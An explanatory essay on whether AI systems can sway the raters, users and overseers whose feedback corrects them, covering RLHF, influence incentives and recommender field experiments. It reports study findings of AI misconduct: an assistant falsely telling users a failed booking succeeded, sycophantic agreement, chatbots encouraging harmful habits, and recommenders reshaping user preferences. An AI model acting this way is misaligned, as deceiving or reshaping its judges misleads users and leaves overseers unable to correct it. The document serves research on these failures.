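# Can AI Systems Influence the Human Feedback Meant to Correct Them?

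## What is the argument from continual correction, and where do the correctors enter it?

People who build AI systems can rarely write down everything they want from them, so they train the systems on a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as clicks or ratings. Proxies leave things out, and a system that pursues one hard enough may score better on it while damaging what it stood for. A common reply is that nobody has to get the proxy right the first time, because people can watch the system, notice when it goes wrong and change the proxy.

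The argument from continual correction depends on correctors, the people and bodies whose judgement is used to correct a system. They include paid raters who compare a chatbot's answers, users who press thumbs-up, testers, auditors and regulators. A feedback channel carries their judgements into the system's training or the decision to release it. But the system also talks to many of these people, selects what they read and sometimes serves as a companion. If it can change how they judge, the correction may go wrong.

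### Proxies, rewards and ratings

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the alignment problem as the gap between what designers truly want and the proxy a system learns from. Its example is a self-driving car that should drive safely and comfortably. A natural proxy is to imitate human drivers, but the car can get better at imitation while becoming less safe. Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, according to the online textbook AI Safety Book, Hanoi once paid residents for rat tails to control its rats, but people cut off the tails and the rat population grew.

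In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score for each, and adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing what to do in each situation, to favour actions that scored well. A chess program can be scored on wins and losses, but nobody has a formula for a good condolence note, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for such tasks. A chatbot drafts two notes, a rater picks the kinder one, and after thousands of such choices the chatbot writes kinder notes.

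Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, divide the process into three steps. Developers first collect the comparisons. They then train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an output, like a junior editor who has learned to guess which drafts the chief editor will accept. The usual formula for turning its scores $R$ into a prediction about two answers $y_0$ and $y_1$ to a prompt $x$ is

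$$P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\right)}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes what usually happens when developers optimize against a fixed one. The reward model's score keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it rises for a while and then often falls.

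A recommender system ranks videos, articles or posts for each user, so someone who watches one cooking clip may be shown ten more. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, as when a friend praises a business plan he expects to fail. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it was sycophantic.

### The argument in premises

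The pessimistic view of proxies is easy to state. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), errors of estimation and errors of specification each open a gap between what developers intend and what a model learns to pursue, and strong optimization turns the gap into failure unless something limits the optimization. Continual correction offers another way out. The optimizer, meaning the training process or trained system that searches for high-scoring behaviour, may run as hard as it likes, provided that people replace the proxy in time:

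1. A proxy comes apart from what people want when a system pushes it hard.
2. People notice the resulting failures.
3. They repair the proxy faster than harm accumulates.
4. So the divergence between the proxy and what people want stays within bounds.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* retells a story that illustrates the premises. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for solving linear optimization problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet, so the proxy did him no harm even though it was terrible.

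Some developers have made continual correction their policy. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes AI progress as a continuous series of systems and says the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, a practice it calls iterative deployment. John Wentworth's more pessimistic essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* also accepts that people can probably fix the problems they can see. It quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to cope "for a while" by recognizing failures and improving the proxies, until the job becomes too complex for human reasoning.

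*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the argument a mathematical form. Its model describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about. Her utility $U$ rises with each attribute, but limited resources prevent her from having more of everything. An AI agent receives a proxy that covers only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. In the paper's example, a content platform has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the designers leave out diversity and well-being because they are hard to measure, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. Total utility then drops to about 14.1. The general theorem is that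 pursuing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off, provided that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute has enough room to fall.

The result changes if the person can correct the robot at regular intervals of length $\delta$. Each time, she checks what has happened and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. She builds each proxy from the attributes to which her utility is most sensitive at that moment, roughly those that yield the most utility per unit of resources. Near the current state, raising that proxy also raises her utility. If the robot changes the world at a speed below $\varepsilon$, the state moves a distance of less than $\varepsilon\delta$ before she checks again. If the proxy stays sound over that distance, each round leaves her better off, until her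 utility is equally sensitive to the top $J+1$ attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also need to assume that the robot wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Without this assumption, the best guarantee she can get comes from switching the robot off immediately. The premise about fast repair has become an inequality requiring that the system not change the world too quickly for people to react.

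An experiment also supports the argument, which is roughly that repeated correction reduces over-optimization without eliminating it. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, each time collecting new preferences on 1,000 instructions and retraining the reward model on them. Over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round, most of all when the reward model was trained on the pooled data from every round so far. For most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four rounds in every design.

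### The judge who stays the same

The argument assumes, usually without saying so, that the system doesn't impair people's ability to notice its failures or change the standards by which they judge it. Dantzig could count on this when his computer recommended vinegar, because it had no way to change his tastes.

The mathematical version makes the same assumption by keeping the function $U$ the same at every step and letting the person see the true state of the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder her ability to adjust the proxy, and they call this preserved interactivity the key to the solution. Suppose that the platform hides the fall in community well-being. She then works out her sensitivities for the wrong state and hands over the wrong proxy, even though she updates it on schedule. Or suppose that using the platform for months leads her to care less about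 well-being. She then leaves it out of the proxy, and by her present standards she is correct to do so. Checking more often may not help in either case, because the speed condition limits how far the robot moves the world but not how much it changes her beliefs or values.

The experiment by Wolf and colleagues has an even more reliable judge. They simulated human raters with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, far larger than the ones under test. They treated its preferences as true quality, so by definition it could not be wrong, and no answer could change it. This is a sensible way to isolate over-optimization, but the encouraging result does not show what would happen with judges who can be won over.

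In practice, the people who correct a system are often its own audience. YouTube's recommender at first maximized clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback as well. Clicks were a bad proxy and the change improved on them, but the feedback came from people whose viewing the recommender was already shaping.

### Five routes of influence

A system has an influence incentive when it scores higher by changing the people who judge it than by leaving them as they are. Researchers have defined this condition formally. A system can influence a corrector in at least five ways.

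- Choosing what the judge sees. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a booking assistant on ratings from simulated users, and when its booking tool failed, it learned to tell users, who could not see the error, that the booking had succeeded.
- Swaying the judgement of one output. In the same experiments a chatbot that answered political questions learned to win higher ratings by agreeing strongly with the user's views, however extreme.
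- Changing the person's lasting preferences. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, imagine a personal assistant, trained on its user's satisfaction, that gradually turns the user into someone who is easier to satisfy.
- Changing who stays to give feedback. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the case of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, which a recommender may register as better performance.
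- Making the judge depend on the judged. A lonely user who relies on a chatbot for comfort may hesitate to mark it down, as may an auditor whose fee comes from the company under audit.

These routes damage different parts of the argument. A hidden error or a flattering answer keeps people from noticing a failure, but someone who later learns the truth can still revise the rating. A preference shift, or a change in what a person wants or approves of, is harder to undo because the person sincerely approves of what she once would have rejected and has no mistake to discover. When dissatisfied users leave, the average rating misleads even if the remaining users are honest and haven't changed. A corrector who depends on the system may see the failure clearly but lack the will or the means to act on it.

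The routes can also combine. Williams and colleagues made some of their simulated therapy clients gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and with these clients the chatbot learned to get good ratings by encouraging harmful habits. They use the term "feedback gaming" for getting good ratings by means the designers would reject.

### Selection without intention

AI systems can influence their correctors without intending to, though some worries about AI involve intent. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, consider it worth preparing soon for models that deliberately interfere with their own safety measures.

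The simplest case is best-of-$n$ sampling, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains. A model produces $n$ answers, and the developer keeps the one that scores highest on the proxy. Suppose that a model with no aim of pleasing anyone happens to flatter the reader in one answer out of ten, and that flattering answers always score higher than the others. With one sample, the reader sees flattery 10% of the time. With sixteen samples from the same model, the chance that at least one answer flatters, and therefore wins, is $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%.

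Training makes such a tilt permanent by changing the model itself. Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all their settings. Their method could find manipulative tactics only through random variation in the model's answers, which it reinforced or discouraged according to the simulated users' ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

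Institutions work in a similar way. In an example from *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an executive pays software developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Over time the software starts to fail silently, so the dashboard looks better but customers are no better off. This can happen without the developers conspiring, or even intending to hide anything, if they keep the changes that reduce the number of error messages.

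Selection can also act on whole systems, and may then bring out influence that ordinary training would not. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender, building the simulation so that recommendations shifted users' interests. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further than without it, although the performance measure had not changed. A recommender whose users happened to become more predictable scored better, and so was copied more often.

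## When does a system gain by changing the people who judge it?

Suppose a news recommender is scored on how well it predicts which article each reader will click. It can score better by learning more about its readers, but also if its recommendations make readers' clicks easier to predict or drive away the readers it keeps getting wrong. Krueger and colleagues call this second process auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. A crash-prediction program trained in summer also receives unfamiliar data in January, but that shift is not auto-induced, because the snow caused it.

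Such shifts can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes drivers brake and prevents the crashes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues regard the recommender's shift as a form of cheating because its designers wanted better guesses about the readers they already had, but the accuracy figure also rises if the recommender changes those readers.

### How moving people improves a forecast

Even a system trained only to predict people can gain by changing them. Researchers study this under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a loop in which developers optimize a model, and deploying the model changes the data on which it must then perform.

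Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, analyse a case small enough to work by hand. A forecaster announces the probability $F$ that a person will do something, and people partly conform to the forecast. Suppose that 70% of them would have done it anyway and that the forecast has a weight of 0.4 in what they do. The true rate is then $P = 0.4F + 0.6 \times 0.7$, and the expected squared error of the forecast is

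$$(F-P)^2 + P(1-P).$$

The first term is ordinary inaccuracy. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true rate, because a person either acts or doesn't. This uncertainty is largest when the rate is 50% and vanishes at 0% and 100%. An honest forecast of 70% leaves the rate at 70% and has an expected error of 0.21. A forecast of 100% raises the rate to 82%, so it is wrong by 18 percentage points, but its expected error is only 0.18, and no other forecast has a lower one. The forecaster gives up some accuracy but reduces its total expected error by making people's behavior more uniform.

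The direction of the effect depends on how people respond. Drivers flock to a road that is forecast to be clear, which makes the forecast less accurate. In the one-period version of the model, when people react against forecasts in this way, a forecaster who allows for its own effect shifts their behavior less than one who ignores it. A recommender is probably closer to the conforming case, where people move toward the prediction, because people tend to grow interested in what they see often. That tendency is an empirical claim, which the model does not prove.

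### Present, revealed and pursued

A system that could gain by influencing the people who judge it may never learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being present, being revealed to a learner, and being pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it shows the behaviour. For example, if a teacher leaves the answer key in an unlocked drawer, every pupil has an incentive to look, but the incentive is hidden from pupils who don't know about the drawer, and a pupil who does know may still not look.

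To find out which training methods reveal an incentive, they built what programmers call a unit test, a check so simple that a failure has few possible explanations. In each round a learner predicts two random numbers,

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ gives the mean and the variance of a bell curve and $s$ is a switch set to 0 or 1. Both numbers average zero, so the best honest guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the switch goes to 0 for the next round, and the first number is then exactly zero, with no variance at all. Guessing slightly above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from it a round later. If the two numbers ordinarily vary equally, a learner pays 0.25 to save 1. It passes the test if it goes on guessing zero.

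Learners trained with gradient descent alone, the standard method, passed the test. Gradient descent adjusts each guess to reduce the current round's error, so a benefit that arrives a round later has no effect on the adjustment. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which replaces the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best. Many of the learners then failed, even though the error measure was the same, especially in large populations with frequent copying. A large population is more likely to contain a learner whose guess is above 0.5, and population-based training copies that learner because its past guesses have made its present task easy.

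The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. The agent's training counts only the present reward, so it should defect every time, and agents trained without an outer loop almost always did. Population-based training again led to cooperation, which counts as a failure in this test.

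Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in 10 of 30 runs even with no outer loop and with the agent set to ignore future rewards. The agent mostly repeats its last move, so its cooperative moves tend to follow other cooperative moves and coincide with high rewards. It then credits the present move with a benefit that the previous one produced. Krueger and colleagues got this result only after giving the agent a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. Without them it always learned to defect, so the failure is possible but not typical.

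### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train at the same time in separate copies of the environment, and after every step each learner moves to the next copy. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so selection does little to favour learners that do this.

This worked in the unit tests. Failures fell nearly to the level seen with plain training, and the Q-learning failures disappeared. One exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

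Swapping failed in the simulated news recommender. When combined with population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed, and without population-based training it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the environment end up with different mixes of users, so a policy that suits one group is wrong for the next. Swapping needs interchangeable environments, and audiences stop being interchangeable once recommenders have changed them.

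### A judge who can change

In the unit tests the scoring rule stays fixed, and the learner only makes its task easier. With a human judge the scores themselves can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, supply a formal language for this. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system moves through states by taking actions and collects a reward at each step. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds the condition of the person who gives the reward:

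$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the outside world can be in, for instance which articles are on the screen.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system, such as her preferences, beliefs or mood.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the system.
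- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the world and the person move to a given pair of new states after action $a_t$.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward that the person gives to one step when she is in cognitive state $\theta$.

This model differs from the standard one in two ways. First, an action can change the cognitive state $\theta$ as well as $s$, so the system can change the person who judges it. Second, two cognitive states may give the same event different rewards, so somebody has to decide which evaluation counts.

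Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning make that decision without anybody discussing it. Each click comes from the user as she is at that moment, and training adds up the clicks. Over $H$ steps, the system therefore maximizes

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H),$$

which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The number $H$ is the optimization horizon, the number of steps of reward that the training takes into account. A system with a horizon of one is myopic.

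An influence incentive now has an exact definition. An objective creates one if every policy that scores best makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. The definition includes changes that are only side effects, so it is wider than one that requires training to give the learner a way to detect the benefit of changing people.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a user named Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state Bob detests them, and each exposure earns the system −100. But one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and in that state he gives each further exposure +100. He returns to his natural state whenever the system stops. A system that exposes him at every step earns

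$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

That comes to −100 for one step, 0 for two and +100 for three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

A critic could reply that the system is right to influence Bob if he gains more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the first Bob's misery can be subtracted from the second Bob's pleasure, which philosophers dispute. The dispute hardly matters for the system's incentives, because training adds the numbers assigned to each whether or not the sum means anything.

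In another example, both versions of a person would rather be left alone. In her original state, she gives the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. In her changed state, she marks more generously, giving 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influence. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet a system that never acts collects 5 points per step, while one that keeps influencing her collects 0 on the first step and 20 on each step after that. The system gets the best real-time score by influencing her at every step except the last. All of the gain comes from her more generous marking rather than from serving her better.

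### How far ahead the training looks

Bob's case suggests that long horizons are dangerous, and Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this. It covers a finite setting with no randomness, where a person has two possible cognitive states, original and changed. The system can reach a position from which a particular action changes her, and she can never change back. Suppose that after the change some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step than any policy that leaves her unchanged. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes her. This is because any reward lost in changing her is fixed, while the reward gained grows with the horizon and eventually exceeds the loss.

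The theorem's conditions are narrower than they may first appear. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops. Real people forget, argue with their friends and change back for reasons of their own. The theorem also applies only if the changed person is a better customer over the long run, which isn't always true.

In another of their examples, a recommender can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait, articles whose headlines promise more than they deliver. Clickbait gets more engagement at first, but it disillusions the user with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A myopic recommender shows clickbait to every trusting user because it optimizes only for the next click. With a longer horizon, the lost trust also counts, so ordinary news becomes the better choice. But if training counts reward only up to a fixed last step, the best policy still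 shows clickbait to a trusting user at that step, since no later loss counts against it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded.

Chatbots may have a similar problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that training on immediate preferences favours replies that feel supportive, often because they agree with and validate the user, even when they leave the user worse off later. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains formally how a bias in raters' preferences can become a stronger tendency to agree in the trained model. The problem doesn't require the model to plan far ahead, and shortening its time horizon further would not help.

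Lengthening the horizon has three effects. The system can discover forms of influence that take many steps, such as building a habit. Influence has more time to make up for any reward lost in exerting it. Delayed harm also counts in the score, if that harm eventually lowers reward. These effects can conflict within a single system. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the change also lets the system gain reward by encouraging addiction, because addicted users stay while disillusioned ones leave.

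The gain from influence does not always rise or fall steadily over time. In one constructed example, a system must commit at the start to either influencing a person or leaving her alone. Leaving her alone gives a reward of 1 at every step. Influencing her gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually dropping below zero.

| Horizon (steps) | Total from leaving her alone | Total from influencing her |
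|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The system gains from influencing its judges only when its horizon is 6 to 15 steps. The example is artificial, but it shows that neither shorter nor longer horizons are always safer.

The order of events within a step also matters. In the model of Tsoy and colleagues, the exaggerated forecast benefited the forecaster after one period because people adapted to it before it was scored. If the forecast is scored before people adapt, a one-period forecaster does best by telling the truth. With two periods, it again gains by distorting its first forecast, because this makes people easier to predict in the second. So a developer can't determine the incentive from the number of steps without also knowing how quickly people respond.

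It is also not always clear that a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by predicting how long the viewing session would last, a method that makes one choice at a time but optimizes for a longer-term result. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying such a recommender, recording how sessions turn out and retraining the predictor on those records is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions become accurate enough, the process converges on the policy that a system planning over the whole session would choose. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that audiences keep changing and that platforms filter and reorder the results, all of which may weaken the effect.

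Myopic training also doesn't protect the judge of the current step from the system's influence. *MONA* (2025) proposes training a system on one step at a time, using a far-sighted overseer's approval, but notes that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of a bad action.

### Retraining on the person who has changed

Under continual correction, the designers would retrain the system once they saw how Bob had changed. But Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show him conspiracy theories, even at times when he no longer believes in them. If the designers train a new reward model on his answers, it will reward what the system is already doing. And if Bob later recovers by chance, a system that follows the new model will turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and point out that periodic retraining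 may not end it, since a person in the locked-in state may ask each time to stay there.

Retraining the reward model more often helps only if the new feedback is collected while the person still objects to the change. This wouldn't work with Bob, because a single exposure converts him. A slower influence would leave some time to collect feedback, but it would come from someone already partly changed, so each new reward model would penalize the change a little less than the one before.

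The designers could instead keep the first reward model permanently. If they trained it on Bob before his conversion, the system would leave him alone. But this can do harm when the person's original preferences were bad for him. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a client who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them. They compare eight candidate objectives for people whose preferences change and find a flaw in each. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes restricting a system to policies that keep its influence on what a person later wants and believes within limits.

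### Incentives that go unpursued

A given system may still not influence anyone, because the DR-MDP describes the best-scoring policy and real training often stops well short of it. In the recommender simulation, population-based training changed users more than plain training only among learners that predicted clicks with over 60% accuracy, and it changed them less at low accuracy. Weak systems apparently could not exploit the opportunity to change users, so a developer who finds no influence in a small model has learned little about a larger one.

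Exploration is another barrier. A learner that tries exposing Bob once gets −100, which discourages it from trying again. It must expose him three steps in a row to see a net gain, and if it picks exposure at random one time in ten, it will do that in only one attempt out of a thousand. A system with a horizon of two steps could never carry out a three-step plan during training, however large the gain. By the same reasoning, influence that raises reward immediately, like flattery or clickbait, should appear first.

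The training data may also fail to connect an early act of influence with its later reward. People change for many reasons besides the system, and an election may change a reader's interests more than any recommender does. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models this by combining the shift a learner causes with a shift from outside, weighted by a number between 0 and 1. In the classical theory, the learner causes the entire shift, which the paper argues is rarely realistic. The larger the outside share, the less a learner has to gain from influence and the harder it is for anyone, including developers, to tell what changed the audience.

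Users can resist, too. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who click less as their opinions drift from their original ones. This limits the drift in the long run, which benefits people who care about keeping their original opinions. But they eventually stop clicking altogether, so the platform gets no more feedback from the users who noticed the drift and minded it.

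In Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, the results held only when the mix of users changed faster than the users' interests did. Carroll and colleagues assume that designers know every reward function a person might come to have and how the person moves between them. Their examples prove that harmful incentives can exist under ordinary training objectives, but they don't show how common or strong those incentives are, or whether recommenders in actual use have discovered harmful long-term strategies.

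## Do recommender algorithms durably change what users want?

The worry about recommenders combines three claims, each needing a different kind of evidence. Experiments clearly support the first claim, that ranking algorithms change what people see. They give mixed support to the second, that what people see changes them in lasting ways. They have barely tested the third and strongest, that algorithms have come to change people because doing so raises the algorithms' scores, as an influence incentive would predict.

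### What the ranking puts on the screen

To find out what an algorithm adds, researchers need something to compare it with. The usual choice is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from followed accounts. They then shuffled the two sets and asked the user about each tweet. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how widely things ordinarily differ. On a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 takes an average tweet past about two thirds of the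 others.)

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied the same platform a few months later, after it was renamed X. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal posts about 3% more likely.

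The pattern was different on Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) moved a sample of users on both platforms to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Those users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the algorithms had apparently been reducing both. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil language.

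Viewers find many YouTube videos through recommendations, so it is hard to separate the recommender's effect from their own taste. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared automated accounts that replayed what real people had watched. The study used 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched, while the other three followed the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar.

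The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real people had chosen, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

These results count against the idea that YouTube's recommender steadily pulls people toward extremes, at least since the company changed it in 2019. They don't settle whether it changes what people want, because the bots have no attitudes to measure and the real viewers made their choices on YouTube while seeing its recommendations. If the recommender had already shaped those viewers' tastes, the method would count the changed tastes as their own preferences.

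### Seven weeks on X

The best evidence that an algorithm in commercial use shifts opinions comes from the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Surveys before and after this period were completed by 4,965 people, 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

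Participants were already using either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, so the random assignment created two experiments. About 76% had been on the algorithmic feed, the default, and the study switched the algorithm off for about half of them. The other 24%, about 1,200 people, had been on the chronological feed, and the study switched the algorithm on for about half of them. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. On the attitude measures, a positive number means a more conservative answer.

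| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes on policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

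Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. For example, people whose algorithm was switched on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the median opinion to about the 55th percentile. If switching the algorithm off had undone the effects of switching it on, the overall figure in the last column would be near −0.12.

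Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the accounts people follow. Participants who were new to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After the study, the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of the other group. Switching the algorithm off doesn't unfollow these accounts, so their posts keep appearing, and the algorithm's influence can last even if nothing in the user's mind has permanently changed.

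The evidence for lasting change is still indirect. The experiment never switched the algorithm on for a group and then off again to see whether their opinions returned to what they had been. The people who stopped using the algorithm had used it before the study began, and nobody knows what they would have thought without it. Their opinions stayed steady, as we would expect whether the algorithm had changed them permanently or never changed them. The people who started using the algorithm were last surveyed at the end of their seven weeks with it, so the survey doesn't show how long their new opinions would last without it.

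The positive result also depends on the minority who had started on the chronological feed. These users had rejected the default and were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to resemble each other, but the groups may still have differed in ways they didn't measure, such as in their desire for control. The shift also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample is too small to be sure.

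Partisan dislike did change in an experiment that altered the feed more selectively. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another.

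After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. But the researchers chose this ranking themselves, so the experiment shows that a feed can change these feelings but doesn't show whether X's own algorithm does. They also took their last measurement the day after the experiment, when the rise in anger and sadness that users had reported while scrolling was no longer detectable.

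### Experiments that found little or no change

The two largest field experiments on political attitudes found no detectable effect. Guess and colleagues kept Facebook and Instagram users on chronological feeds for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of content, but their political knowledge, their polarization on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023), cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable change in any of eight attitude measures.

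Gauthier and colleagues point out that the chronological-feed experiment on Meta's platforms only tested switching the algorithm off, and that switching it off had no political effect on X either. If the algorithm's main effect happens early and persists through the accounts users follow, a test that begins years later will miss it. Milli and colleagues add that publishers and other users keep writing for the algorithm while a few participants have it switched off. An experiment on individuals can't detect a change in what everyone posts.

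In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site to avoid the problem of earlier exposure on the same site. It looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched. For others, the suggestions were evenly split between the two sides. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average.

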